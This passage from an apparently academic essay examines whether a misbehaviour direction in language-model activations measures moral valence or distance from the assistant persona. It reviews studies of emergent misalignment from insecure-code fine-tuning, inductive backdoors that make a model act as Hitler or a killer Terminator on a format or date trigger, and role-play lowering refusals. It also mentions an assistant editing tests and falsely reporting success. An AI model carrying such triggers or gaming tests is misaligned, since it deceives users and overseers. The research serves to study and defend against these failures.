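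Cruel and kind characters write different things, so both subtractions capture differences in vocabulary and subject matter as well as morals. Nadaf's identical-text method avoids this problem. For each question, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote one answer under a neutral prompt. It then read that answer as the words of "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and again as those of a careful, helpful writer. A check of the token identifiers confirmed that the answer was identical both times. Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer's tokens in each reading and subtracted one average from the other, so the difference could only come from what the model had been told about the writer.

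He did this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and at 24 layers, which gave 288 differences per domain. He then kept the four directions that best summarised each domain's differences. These four directions and all their combinations form a subspace. On average, the subspaces for different domains shared 0.51 of their squared length, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The subspaces therefore had something in common, and it was mostly not subject matter, since the combined persona directions shared only 0.097 with a set that he built from changes of topic.

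Identical text does not remove the confound with distance, however, because a writer described as cautious and helpful sounds more like the default assistant than one described as reckless. Changing the descriptions would fix this. The model could read the same answer four times, as the words of a well-meaning AI assistant, a malicious AI assistant, a well-meaning ship's cook and a malicious ship's cook. That would give a valence direction for each role and a distance direction between the roles, all from the same answer tokens.

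The method has two other limits. The descriptions differ in wording and sometimes in length, and traces of them may carry over into the activations that follow. The method also measures how a model represents a speaker while reading, which may differ from how it represents itself while writing. Directions from identical text are therefore best used alongside directions from the characters' own answers.

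### How far the directions overlap

The cosine between Nadaf's directions and the assistant direction is 0.565. Its square is 0.32, so about a third of the squared length is shared. The cosine is an average over three layers with no confidence interval, and Nadaf's records list it among the values that nobody has recomputed. It may also overstate the overlap between distance and valence itself, because Nadaf's careful writer closely resembles the assistant.

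A second set of figures seems inconsistent at first. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) built an assistant-voice direction in OLMo-3-7B by subtracting texts in a neutral voice from matched texts in the assistant's voice. The direction's average cosine with the directions for individual moral foundations (categories of moral concern such as care and fairness) was only 0.085 in absolute value. Yet projecting it onto a three-dimensional moral subspace preserved 0.51 of its length.

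Part of the gap between 0.085 and 0.51 is arithmetic. The length of a direction's projection onto a subspace is the square root of the sum of its squared cosines with the subspace's perpendicular axes. Three cosines of just under 0.3 are enough to give 0.51, so a direction can be fairly close to a subspace without being close to any one axis in it. But if the six foundation directions were perpendicular, six cosines of 0.085 would give a length of only 0.21, so arithmetic can't explain the whole gap. The rest probably comes from the materials, because the subspace was built from three other datasets, of everyday moral stories, fables and short ethical statements.

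The assistant's voice scored 0.51, which is high on this scale. It was almost as close to the moral subspace as a moral direction that had been left out of it. When Reblitz-Richardson left out each dataset's moral direction in turn and projected it onto the other two, the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.64. About 95% of random directions, drawn to vary in the same way as real activations, scored below about 0.27.

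"Moral" also means different things in the two papers. Nadaf contrasted a bad adviser with a good one, while Reblitz-Richardson contrasted morally loaded text with neutral text. The loaded examples include both a person who tells the truth in a job interview and a greedy dog who loses its bone. A direction built from this second contrast measures whether morality is at issue, so a saint and a villain could both score high on it. A near-zero cosine with that direction is therefore compatible with a large overlap between the assistant and good conduct. Neither paper measured valence with the speaker held fixed.

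### Held-out characters and random directions

A direction will always separate the characters that the researcher built it from. Suppose the activations of ten kind and ten cruel characters are pure noise, independent and equally variable in all 5,120 dimensions. The two groups would still be about 32 standard deviations apart along the difference of their means. Real activations vary in far fewer dimensions, but even with noise in only 40, the gap would be 2.8 standard deviations. The gap between new kind and cruel characters would be zero on average, so the scores have to come from characters that were not used to build the direction.

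Random directions provide a baseline for overlaps, but only if they resemble real activations. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, drew random directions with the same pattern of variation as each model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension accounted for 59% of the variance, and almost every random direction leaned towards it. The 95th percentile for the cosine between two such directions was 0.995, so a cosine of 0.9 between valence and distance in that model would be within the range expected by chance. Nadaf's 0.565 comes from a larger model in the same family, and he gives no such baseline for it.

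Token position also affects the results. A useful check is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the activations use. It is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of their squares. Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06. At the last token before the answer begins, Reblitz-Richardson found a ratio of 14.7 in OLMo-3, compared with more than 40 across the text of the request. With so few dimensions in use, random directions projected onto the moral subspace at up to 0.557, and genuine moral directions at only 0.40 to 0.47. A low score at that token therefore can't show that a direction has no moral content. Every experiment should include a direction known to be moral as a positive control, measured at the same token position.

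### Whitening

Researchers usually correct for dominant dimensions by rescaling the activations before comparing directions. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 only because their first coordinates are so large. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has one of 1, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0.

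Standardisation rescales each dimension to have the same variance. Whitening also removes the correlations between dimensions, so that the activations vary equally in every direction. This requires a good estimate of those correlations, which takes many more samples than dimensions, or some form of smoothing. Reblitz-Richardson used standardisation, which raised the participation ratio in Qwen from 1.0 to 39. In OLMo-3, which has no dominant dimension, the conclusions were the same before and after standardisation, as expected if the rescaling isn't creating the result.

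Two ways of correcting the baseline can give opposite results. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a direction for refusing requests was closer to the moral subspace than control directions were. After standardisation, the refusal direction was closer, scoring 0.20 against 0.10 for the controls. Deleting the dominant dimensions instead reversed the result, with the refusal direction at 0.21 and the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson advises measuring at a different position or in a different format, because no correction of the baseline will fix the data. A study of valence and distance should likewise try both corrections and report any disagreement.

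### Removing each direction from the other

Comparing the misbehaviour direction's raw cosines with valence and distance is misleading when those two directions overlap. Suppose valence points towards bad conduct, distance points away from the assistant, and the cosine between them is 0.565. If the misbehaviour direction has a cosine of 0.70 with valence, the overlap alone would give it a cosine of about 0.40 with distance (0.70 × 0.565). A measured cosine of 0.40 with distance would therefore be no evidence of a separate distance component.

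Orthogonalising corrects for this. To remove distance from valence, the researcher subtracts 0.565 times the distance direction from the valence direction and rescales the remainder to length one. Here the remainder has a cosine of 0.57 with the misbehaviour direction, so valence contributes something beyond what it shares with distance. When valence is removed from distance instead, the cosine is about 0.01, which means distance contributes almost nothing of its own.

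Both orders are necessary because each assigns the shared part to the direction that is left unchanged. Suppose the raw cosines had both been 0.60. Each remainder would then have a cosine of 0.32, and a researcher who computed only one could report either that valence matters beyond distance or that distance matters beyond valence, depending on which one they chose. Nadaf removed the assistant direction from his persona directions but did not run the reverse, so we don't know what the assistant direction would do without the shared part.

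Three practical points follow from the algebra.

- The two remainders are not independent of each other. With an overlap of 0.565 their cosine is −0.565, so a regression should use one whole direction and one remainder.
- Directions at right angles can still give correlated scores if the activations vary unevenly. Whitening has to come before orthogonalising.
- A high overlap leaves little to work with. At 0.565 the remainder keeps 83% of the original length, but at 0.95 it keeps only 31%, and noise may make up much of that.

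### The assistant direction in other languages

Yoo and colleagues repeated the extraction on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The cosine with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Languages less common on the web tended to have axes further from the English one. Noise is not the main reason for Swahili's low cosine, since two separate Swahili runs agreed at 0.886 and the standard correction for unreliable measurements raises the cosine only to about 0.41.

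Part of the difference may come from how well the model plays roles. The judge rated 82% of responses as fully role-played in the best-resourced languages and 38% in the least-resourced, and Yoo and colleagues used only the fully role-played responses to build the role averages. But they found the same trend without this filter, and also in the default assistant's activations, which involve no role-playing.

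In all 30 other languages, the ordinary assistant lay closer to the role-playing end of the English axis than it did in English. A model that answers politely in Swahili would therefore seem to have drifted from its persona, even though only the language has changed. Each language needs its own axis and zero point. Outsiders who speak in dialect or use some foreign words may also get inflated distance scores because of their language.

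These results also weaken the idea that the assistant is a single fixed point. The Chinese axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, although Chinese is one of the best-represented languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may have an extra component of rule-following, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, distance scores in different languages measure distance from slightly different characters.

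### Moral valence and pleasantness

Bad conduct is usually unpleasant to read about, so a direction built from good and bad behaviour may mostly measure pleasantness. Pleasantness depends on content as well as tone. A surgeon's description of an amputation is unpleasant even in a neutral voice, though the surgeon is doing something good. Bad conduct can also be pleasant to read about, as when a swindler treats a victim to a delightful dinner.

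The closest available evidence comes from a control in the refusal paper by Reblitz-Richardson, who identified the moral directions in Llama-3.1-8B that influence whether the model refuses a request, then measured how much of them other sets of directions could reproduce. Four directions derived from contrasts in the harmfulness of requests captured 0.21, four from contrasts in sentiment (positive or negative feeling) captured 0.24, and random directions captured less than 0.002. Sentiment accounted for at least as much of this moral structure as harm did, so researchers can't assume that a "moral" direction is free of sentiment.

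Researchers can address this by building a separate pleasantness direction from material with no moral content, such as fresh bread against sour milk, or a sunny picnic against a wet one. A moral valence direction should score the two items in each pair about equally. It should also rank the swindler's dinner below the surgeon's amputation. If it fails either test, the researcher can remove the pleasantness direction from it, again in both orders. Qwen's healer-to-saboteur component would be a good candidate for these tests, because the robot's place among the saboteurs suggests that the component may be measuring warmth.

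### Can the two factors ever be independent?

Harmlessness is part of the assistant's default character, so a sceptic may object that even a kind outsider already partly resembles the assistant, and that no choice of text can vary moral valence and distance from the assistant independently.

Moral valence and distance from the assistant are correlated in the models people use, but a regression can separate them if it has enough unusual cases, such as harmful assistants and kind personas far from the assistant. These cases may be rare in ordinary use, but a researcher can produce as many as the experiment needs.

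Some evidence also suggests that the assistant isn't simply the good end of a moral scale. Lu and colleagues found the default assistant at the very edge of the first component, but well inside the range on each of the next nine. On the third component in Qwen, it falls between the healers and the saboteurs. In OLMo-3, the overlap between the assistant's voice and morality hardly changed during assistant training, though it should have grown if that training had fused the two. Reblitz-Richardson measured an average cosine with the moral foundations of 0.076 before assistant training and 0.085 after it, and the projection onto the moral subspace was 0.51 both times. This is only indirect evidence against the objection, because those directions measure moral content, not goodness.

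The objection is partly right. The traits in Lu and colleagues' list that lie nearest the default assistant include "generous" in Qwen and "supportive" in Llama, and a character without those traits is in some sense a different character. An experiment can estimate what valence and distance each add beyond the other, but it cannot divide up the part they share, and the researcher should report that part as shared. This is acceptable with an overlap like Nadaf's. If a cleaner measurement put the overlap near 0.95, the two readings would make almost the same predictions in that model, and the researcher would have to use a model in which the assistant persona is weaker or absent.

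## Testing kind characters who are not the assistant

Once a researcher has separate scores for valence and distance, the easiest unusual case to produce is a good character who is nothing like the assistant. A prompt can make a model play an angel, a village healer, a gentle poet or a doctor from another century. It is harder to choose characters who are indisputably kind and to match each one with a cruel character who is otherwise nearly the same.

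### Choosing the characters

Each type of character has its own weakness. A healer who gives sensible advice in calm prose may differ little from the assistant persona. A poet is far enough from it, since Lu and colleagues found the poet among the five roles whose activations least resembled the default assistant's in Gemma and Qwen. But a poet may answer in verse, which adds a large difference in style. An angel is good almost by definition, though some angels in scripture deliver punishments. A historical figure has a detailed biography but also the morals of the period. Using several characters of each type keeps the result from depending on any one of these weaknesses.

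Ratings by ordinary readers give an independent judgement of who is kind. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales between two opposites, such as cruel and kind. After cleaning, the data cover 2,000 characters and 414 scales, typically with 26 raters for each character on each scale. Average ratings from random halves of the raters correlated at 0.865. A researcher could choose kind outsiders from characters who average above 70 out of 100 towards "kind", and cruel ones from those below 30. Because the volunteers made these ratings years before the experiment, researchers can't adjust them to fit the projections.

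The scale should measure morality, not warmth, so that the sample keeps characters who are gruff but kind or charming but cruel.

A character's reputation can also differ from the way the character talks. Geng and colleagues built a direction for each trait in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used these to score the quoted lines of 256 characters. The median correlation between a character's scores and its human ratings was only 0.33, and the correlation was negative for about 5% of characters. Little John's blunt lines scored as cold and self-interested, although readers rate him as a warm companion. Human ratings are still a good way to select characters, but a judge who doesn't know which character is speaking should check that the model's answers are kind.

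### Matching each character with a cruel twin

Some twins already exist in fiction. Gandalf and Saruman in *The Lord of the Rings* are old wizards of the same order who speak in a similar register, but Gandalf serves the free peoples and Saruman betrays them. A researcher can also write new twins, such as two village healers who live in the same decade and have the same training and vocabulary, except that one enjoys her patients' suffering.

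Differences in competence can confound a comparison between kind and cruel characters. In the trait directions that Geng and colleagues extracted, the largest component ran from knowledgeable and precise to ignorant and vague, and it explained 37% of the variance. Warmth came second, with 22%. If the kind characters are scholars and the cruel ones are thugs, the pairs differ most along the competence component, which has the least to do with morals.

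Style includes how much of an answer is narration. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that some of the features that move a model from the assistant towards a role-played persona also move it towards storytelling, and suggests that role-play and storytelling partly share a mechanism. If one twin describes entering the room and the other only answers the question, their measured distances from the assistant may differ for that reason alone. The prompts should ask both twins for direct speech, or allow both the same amount of scene-setting.

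Matching characters on distance requires a direction that measures distance separately from badness. In the earlier toy model, where the coordinates are badness and distance, the axis from the assistant to the average role leans towards badness. A kind outsider at (0, 5) scores 4.5 on this axis. A cruel character at (5, 2.5) also scores 4.5, because half its score comes from badness. A researcher who matched twins on this axis would therefore pair the kind character with a villain only half as far from the assistant. If distance does raise misbehaviour, that villain would misbehave less than one correctly matched on distance. Using the direction from the assistant to a separate set of kind outsiders avoids most of this problem.

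### Checking that the model plays the part

Lu and colleagues used a judge to check whether the model had adopted each role. It gave full performances a 3 and half-adopted ones, in which the model still presents itself as an AI, a 2. Its instructions give an altruistic AI as an example of a 2 for the role of "altruist", and that is close to a description of the default assistant. Half-adopted answers like this make kind characters look more like the assistant than they are. If full performances would score 4 on the misbehaviour direction and half-adopted ones 0, a set in which 40% are half-adopted would average 2.4, and the evidence that the direction measures distance from the assistant would look weaker than it should.

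Cruel characters pose a different problem because models play them less well than kind ones. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) had leading models play characters ranging from moral paragons to villains, and role-play quality fell steadily as the characters became less moral. The models had most trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression. So the cruel answers that pass the filter may be angrier than the character requires. Keeping a question only if both twins answered it fully in character would partly fix this. Geng and colleagues also found that models were less likely to suppress an unpleasant trait when the prompt named a character known for it, such as Petyr Baelish for cunning, than when it named only the trait.

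Asking for the character's name is too weak a test of whether a model has taken on the character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They asked each character five questions about identity, such as name and birthplace, and five open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. With a detailed prompt, the model answered every identity question correctly, but its open answers averaged only 59 out of 100 for staying in character. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised this score to 86.8. A prompted character can therefore have the right name and birthplace but still hold many of the assistant's opinions, which is a serious defect in an experiment about morals.

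### The morals of the period

Albert Schweitzer ran a hospital in Gabon and won the Nobel Peace Prize, but he also wrote about Africans in paternalistic terms that many readers now find offensive. A model that plays him well may express those views, and a judge model may then mark the answer as misaligned. Older figures raise the same problem with their views on slavery, the status of women and the punishment of children. They may also give dangerous advice in good faith. For example, a devoted physician of 1800 would bleed a patient with a fever.

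In the regression from the crossed design, this inflates the distance coefficient c, which compares the kind outsider with the good assistant. The comparison between twins is less affected because both come from the same period and share many of its views. A study that used only historical figures could therefore find an apparent distance effect that was actually caused by the figures' nineteenth-century views.

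Comparing a historical character with an ordinary person of the same era, like the five that Sturgeon and colleagues included, shows how much of the score comes from the period. The judge can also score the intention to harm separately from outdated beliefs. Modern and invented characters should make up much of the sample. If they score low while historical ones score high, the period is the likely cause of the difference.

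### The angel and the demon

In the nearest existing test, Lu and colleagues gave models one of 275 roles and then a harmful request, such as how to carry out a successful ransomware attack. Combining 2,750 opening turns with 440 requests produced 1.21 million second-turn answers per model. A judge model labeled which answers were harmful, and its labels matched a human's 91.6% of the time in a check of 200 answers.

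Harm was very rare near the assistant and rose with distance (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52), but the demon did more harm than the angel at about the same distance. The 2,750 turns aren't independent, but even if each role counted as a single case, the 95% interval around 0.39 would stay well above zero, from about 0.28 to 0.49.

A correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 means that distance accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance in harm between opening turns. Sampling noise doesn't explain the rest, because each turn's rate averages 440 answers and has a standard error of at most 2.4 percentage points. So the distance reading needs something else to explain most of the variation. Part of it could be a curved relationship or an imperfect measure of distance, but neither would obviously explain why harm differs between an angel and a demon.

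We cannot use the correlation to decide between the other two readings, as two hypothetical cases show. In both cases, the roles are spread evenly over the range of distances.

- In the first, half the roles at every distance are cruel. Kind roles never comply with harmful requests, and cruel ones comply in proportion to their distance. This is a gate that opens gradually, and the correlation between distance and harm is 0.45.
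- In the second, cruel roles all comply at the same rate and kind ones never do, so distance has no effect of its own. But the share of cruel roles rises steadily from 10% nearest the assistant to 90% furthest away. This is pure valence, and the correlation is 0.46.

Both values fall inside the range that Lu and colleagues found. Telling the cases apart requires analyzing kind and cruel roles separately. If valence alone matters, harm should not rise with distance in either group. If distance alone matters, harm should rise equally in both. If the gate reading is right, harm should stay low among the kind roles and rise with distance among the cruel ones. Independent raters could sort the 275 roles by moral character, and the existing answers would then be enough to test these three predictions.

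Lu and colleagues favour something like the gate reading, which explains the low harm near the assistant, the rise with distance and the difference between the angel and the demon. The valence reading explains that difference equally well, but it explains the other two findings only if wicked roles are more common far from the assistant. This is plausible because writers of role lists tend to put consultants and reviewers near the assistant and rarely include a malicious consultant.

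The tilt of the Assistant Axis slightly strengthens the case against the distance reading. If badness adds to a character's measured distance from the assistant, a demon that scores the same as an angel on the axis is closer to the assistant in other respects, yet it does more harm.

The experiment doesn't settle the question, for three reasons. The angel and the demon are one pair out of 275 roles, and nobody matched them on competence or style. The comparison also doesn't show whether the angel was as safe as the assistant. If the angel complied twice as often as the assistant, distance would have an effect of its own even in a good character. Finally, the experiment measured compliance, but the readings are about what the misbehaviour direction encodes. If the angel scored as high on that direction as the demon, the direction would encode distance, even though the two behave differently.

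### Fine-tuning a model into a character

A prompted character lasts only as long as the prompt, while emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning, and the two may differ in depth. To test this, Sturgeon and colleagues had a model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often it stood by the claim. Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned as historical figures defended the false beliefs of their eras 14.2% of the time. The same model with emergent misalignment defended 56% of the false claims in its test. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations whether the model represents a statement as true. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, fine-tuning as a historical figure raised the scores of the era's false beliefs by 0.05, and emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities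 by 0.28.

More thorough character training, in which the model also learns from self-descriptions written as the character, raised the defence rate for era beliefs to 62%, so the difference between characters and emergent misalignment is not simply that one is shallow and the other deep. A result from prompted angels may not carry over to fine-tuned ones, so the experiment needs both kinds.

The most striking example of a fine-tuned character is a bad one, Adolf Hitler. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) wrote 90 questions and answers that match his biography, such as one giving Wagner as his favourite music. Each answer is harmless and does not identify Hitler on its own. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 behaved like Hitler and became broadly misaligned. In a second version, the researchers gave the biographical answers a distinctive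 format and mixed them into a dataset in which 97% of the examples were ordinary helpful ones. The model then behaved like Hitler only when the format appeared.

No answer in the training data recommended harm, so the model's morals must have come from what it had already learned about Hitler. The researchers explain this kind of result in Bayesian terms. A helpful modern assistant would be very unlikely to give all 90 answers, but Hitler would give them naturally, so training makes the model more likely to adopt his character, including his other traits. They make the argument in detail for a model that was trained on nineteenth-century bird names and began to act as if it lived in that century. The Hitler result is good evidence that fine-tuning can select a whole character from a few facts. It does not separate valence from distance, because Hitler is both extremely bad and very unlike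 the assistant.

The Terminator experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closer to separating moral valence from distance to the assistant persona. In the first film, set in 1984, the Terminator is a machine sent to kill, and in the sequels the same actor plays one that protects people. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the benevolent goals of the later character. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals, which appeared nowhere in its training data. The two Terminators are an excellent matched pair because they share a body, manner and competence but have opposite morals. If distance from the assistant persona alone produced misbehaviour, the protector should be about as dangerous as the killer, and changing the year should make little difference.

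The Terminator result also fits the gate reading's claim that leaving the assistant persona makes harm possible. The training contained only good goals, but it moved the model to a character who also has a murderous version, and one detail in the prompt was enough to elicit that version. However, the test used a famous character whose evil version is well documented, and a kind cook with no evil version might be much harder to turn harmful. Because a single prompt detail had such a large effect, researchers who test a kind character other than the assistant should vary the date, place and occasion of the conversation before they call it safe.

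Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared training on bad character with training on bad advice. For each of three subjects (health, careers and car maintenance), they had GPT-5 answer 6,000 user questions as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the answers. They trained comparison models on incorrect advice that expressed no particular character.

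The evil-character models became much more misaligned than the incorrect-advice models, which scored near zero. This gap is partly due to the scoring, since the judge counted only clear malice or promotion of illegal or unethical acts, not answers that were merely wrong. The evil models kept their scores on a general knowledge test, while the incorrect-advice models got worse. This suggests that training changed the evil models' disposition, not their ability. Training examples that moved activations further along an "evil" persona vector led to stronger evil behaviour.

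The results for the other two characters are harder to explain by valence alone. Su and colleagues presented 100 malicious instructions, framed to suit each character, and counted an attack as successful only if the model gave usable help. The original models helped at most 1% of the time. After training, the evil character helped in 76% of cases in Llama and 81% in Qwen. The hallucinating character, which makes things up but has no malice, helped in 72% and 81%, and the sycophantic one in 56% and 45%. Malice was therefore not necessary for compliance. But neither of these characters is good, since one deceives people and the other flatters them. The framings also differed between characters.

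All three training prompts described a kind of assistant, so none of these models counts as an outsider in the crossed design. The evil model is also a poor example of harm in the assistant's own voice, because its instructions demanded overt malice. Su and colleagues did not train any benevolent characters.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained a model to be a kind character far from the assistant persona and then measured its misalignment on open-ended questions. Recent work still concentrates on bad traits. For example, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned five models only on unsafe and sycophantic answers.

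The closest test of fine-tuning a model on kind characters other than the assistant is in *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), in which Zhao, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct separately on 95 characters from a role-play dataset. The original model refused 98.46% of the harmful requests in a standard test, and the fine-tuned models refused 74.78% on average. The refusal rate was 94.0% for Queen Catherine and 88.9% for Stephen Hawking, but 44.7% for Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, and 23.5% for Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) found a similar pattern after sorting the same 95 characters into 21 villains and 74 others. Safety scores fell steadily as the villains' share of the training dialogue rose from zero to half.

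These figures are evidence against distance as the whole explanation, but the characters may differ in distance as well as morals. Hawking explains things clearly for a general audience, much as the assistant does, and Krueger does not. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, which could account for the small losses among the kind characters. Kind characters also did not always prevent harmful answers. The model justified something harmful in the playful manner of Po, the good-natured hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, from whom Zhao and colleagues take their title. Refusal is also a narrower outcome than misalignment, since a model can refuse to explain ransomware and still give malicious advice about a marriage.

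*Story Imprinting* (2026) measured harmful advice after training on good characters. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another, then had an automated user ask the model for advice. The model gave harmful advice in none of 720 conversations with a polite user and in 0.9% of another 720 in which the user became rude. The original model's rates were 0% and 0.3%. The test could detect harm, because replacing 100 of the stories with ones in which an insulted helper gives bad advice raised the rate with rude users to 16%. But the model had learned to write about kind people rather than to be one. The helpers also resembled the assistant, and the same paper shows that the assistant picks up more from characters that resemble it. We can therefore infer little from this result about kind characters who are far from the assistant.

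The Hitler experiment suggests a better design, because its training data contained no moral content. It would use four kinds of fine-tuned model:

1. A kind outsider, trained on about 90 harmless biographical answers. For Schweitzer, the favourite composer would be Bach.
2. A cruel twin of the same era and background, trained on answers to the same questions.
3. A scrambled control, trained on the same kinds of facts drawn from many different people, so that no single character fits them. Sturgeon and colleagues used shuffled facts in this way for characters that they set up in the prompt.
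4. An assistant control, trained on the default assistant's own answers to the same questions.

One pair would be weak evidence, so the study needs dozens of pairs and more than one training run for each. This is practical, since Zhao and colleagues trained 95 models. An easier start would be to recreate the historical figures that Sturgeon and colleagues trained, using their public training data, then ask them the usual misalignment questions and measure their projections.

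The kind and cruel models must also learn their characters equally well. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the rate of a trait outside the training subject rises with its rate inside it, roughly in a straight line after a probit transformation. This transformation converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If the line has an intercept of −1 and a slope of 0.5, a model that shows the trait on 50% of questions inside the subject will show it on 16% outside, and a model at 84% inside will be at 31% outside. The second model's outside rate is about twice the first's, even though both models follow the same line. Researchers could train each character for several lengths of time and compare misalignment at equal levels of role adoption.

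As in the crossed design, high projections for both the kind and the cruel models would support the distance reading, while a high projection for the cruel model alone would fit both the valence and gate readings. To tell those two apart while still using an outsider character, the researcher can put equal pressure on the kind outsider and the assistant, for instance by telling each that the user has cheated it and deserves no help. The kind outsider should turn harmful sooner than the assistant if leaving the assistant persona opens a gate, but the two should resist equally well if only morals matter and they are equally good.

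## Testing harm done in the assistant's own voice

Experiments with kind characters other than the assistant test whether a change of character is enough to raise the projection on the misbehaviour direction. To test whether bad conduct is enough, an experiment can keep the assistant's voice and change only its conduct. This harmful assistant should have a high projection only if the direction tracks moral valence rather than distance from the assistant persona.

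A researcher can produce the harmful-assistant cell in two ways. One is to have an unmodified model write or read harmful text in the assistant's voice and measure the projection over that text. The other is to fine-tune a model on such text and test it on unrelated questions. Most of the published evidence comes from fine-tuning, but a model trained on data from this cell may not stay in it. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code asserted that AIs should enslave humans, which is not the assistant's usual voice. A high misalignment rate after such training shows that harm in the assistant's voice can cause misbehavior, but it doesn't show whose voice the model is using when it misbehaves.

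### Four kinds of harm

Calm but bad medical advice is the easiest case to control. In a good answer, the assistant might tell a parent that a baby with a high fever needs to see a doctor today. For the harmful version, the researcher might replace "today" with "next week". Every other word stays the same, so the researcher can compare activations on the identical words that follow the change. The model also has to be able to identify the advice as dangerous, which the researcher can check by asking it in a separate conversation. If it can't, that may be the only reason for a low projection.

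For silent insecure code, the assistant completes an ordinary programming request but leaves a security hole in the program without mentioning it. Code has very little tone, so the assistant's manner hardly changes. Intent is also hard to infer from the code, because a careless programmer could write the same thing.

A flattering assistant might praise a business plan that will cost the user their savings. Flattery is harder to keep in the cell because lavish praise is warmer than the assistant's normal tone. The good version should be just as warm but honest about the plan's faults. Su and colleagues trained their sycophantic assistant on answers from a model told to be a sycophant, so the assistant's manner may have changed as well as its conduct.

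An assistant can also game a test. For example, when a user asks it to fix a program that fails its automatic tests, the assistant might edit the tests instead and report success. This is clearly dishonest, but the harm to the user is indirect and may be small, so the cell should include other cases too.

### Checking that the voice has not changed

A judge who notices that an answer is dangerous may decide for that reason alone that it doesn't sound like the assistant. A researcher can avoid this problem by training a classifier only on harmless answers, some from the default assistant and some from other characters, so that it can't learn to link harm with either group. If the classifier attributes 96% of the harmless answers written in the assistant's voice to the assistant, it should do the same for close to 96% of the harmful answers written in that voice.

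The distance score gives a second check, provided it uses the direction from the good assistant to kind outsiders. The harmful assistant should score near zero, within equivalence bounds that the researcher sets in advance.

With a fine-tuned model, the researcher should apply both checks to the harmful answers, because a model can keep its usual voice in answers to everyday questions but lose it in harmful ones. It would also help to report separate misalignment rates for answers in the assistant's voice and for all other answers.

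Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, need their reasoning checked too, because a check of the final answer alone could miss a change in persona. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini often referred in its reasoning to its role as ChatGPT. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, it mentioned other personas much more often, including a "bad boy persona".

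Models fine-tuned on code may also start to answer ordinary questions in code. In one series of fine-tuned models from Drake and Eberstadt, the share of answers in prose ranged from 12% to about 80%. Judges rarely count code as misaligned, so a model that answers mostly in code can appear safe. The share of prose answers should therefore accompany every misalignment rate.

### Insecure code and its two controls

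Betley and colleagues compared insecure code with two controls. In the secure control, the assistant answers the same kind of coding request with safe code, which changes its conduct. In the educational control, the user asks for vulnerable code for a security course, and the assistant supplies it. The code is almost the same as in the insecure dataset, but the intent behind it is different because the user knows about the vulnerabilities and wants them. All three datasets use the same format, a user's request followed by an assistant's answer.

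The difference in intent has a large effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports 35.8% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 0.6% after training on educational code. The educational models had still learned to write insecure code, since *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that such models do so about as often as models trained without the educational context. This is good evidence against a pure distance account, as long as distance is defined without reference to harm.

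The educational control is weaker than it looks, because the educational models become more misaligned when test prompts repeat the educational context. With that context, their misalignment rate rose from 0.6% to 7.3%, and it reached 25.2% on a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. *Inoculation Prompting* found a similar effect with a prompt that said only that the user was teaching a class on cybersecurity. The original model did not misbehave with that prompt, so the training must have caused the effect. Researchers should therefore test educational models both with and without the context from their training.

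Part of this effect depends on who wrote the training answers. The figures above come from answers by Claude, a model from another company, so the model being trained was learning unfamiliar phrasing as well as new behavior. *Conditional misalignment* repeated the experiment with answers from GPT-4.1, the model being trained, which makes it the most literal test so far of harm in a model's own voice. Insecure code still produced 26.2% misaligned answers, but the educational models now gave almost none (0.05%), even with the educational context in the prompt. Unfamiliar phrasing may therefore explain about a quarter of the effect of insecure code and nearly all of the misalignment hidden in the educational models.

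Models trained on the two versions of the code don't always write insecure code equally often. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a similar educational framing, the misalignment rate fell from 4.75% to 0.0% of all answers. But the share of insecure programs among the model's coherent code also fell, from 27.8% to 9.7%. Because the model had learned less of the bad behavior, the change in intent may not explain the whole improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run.

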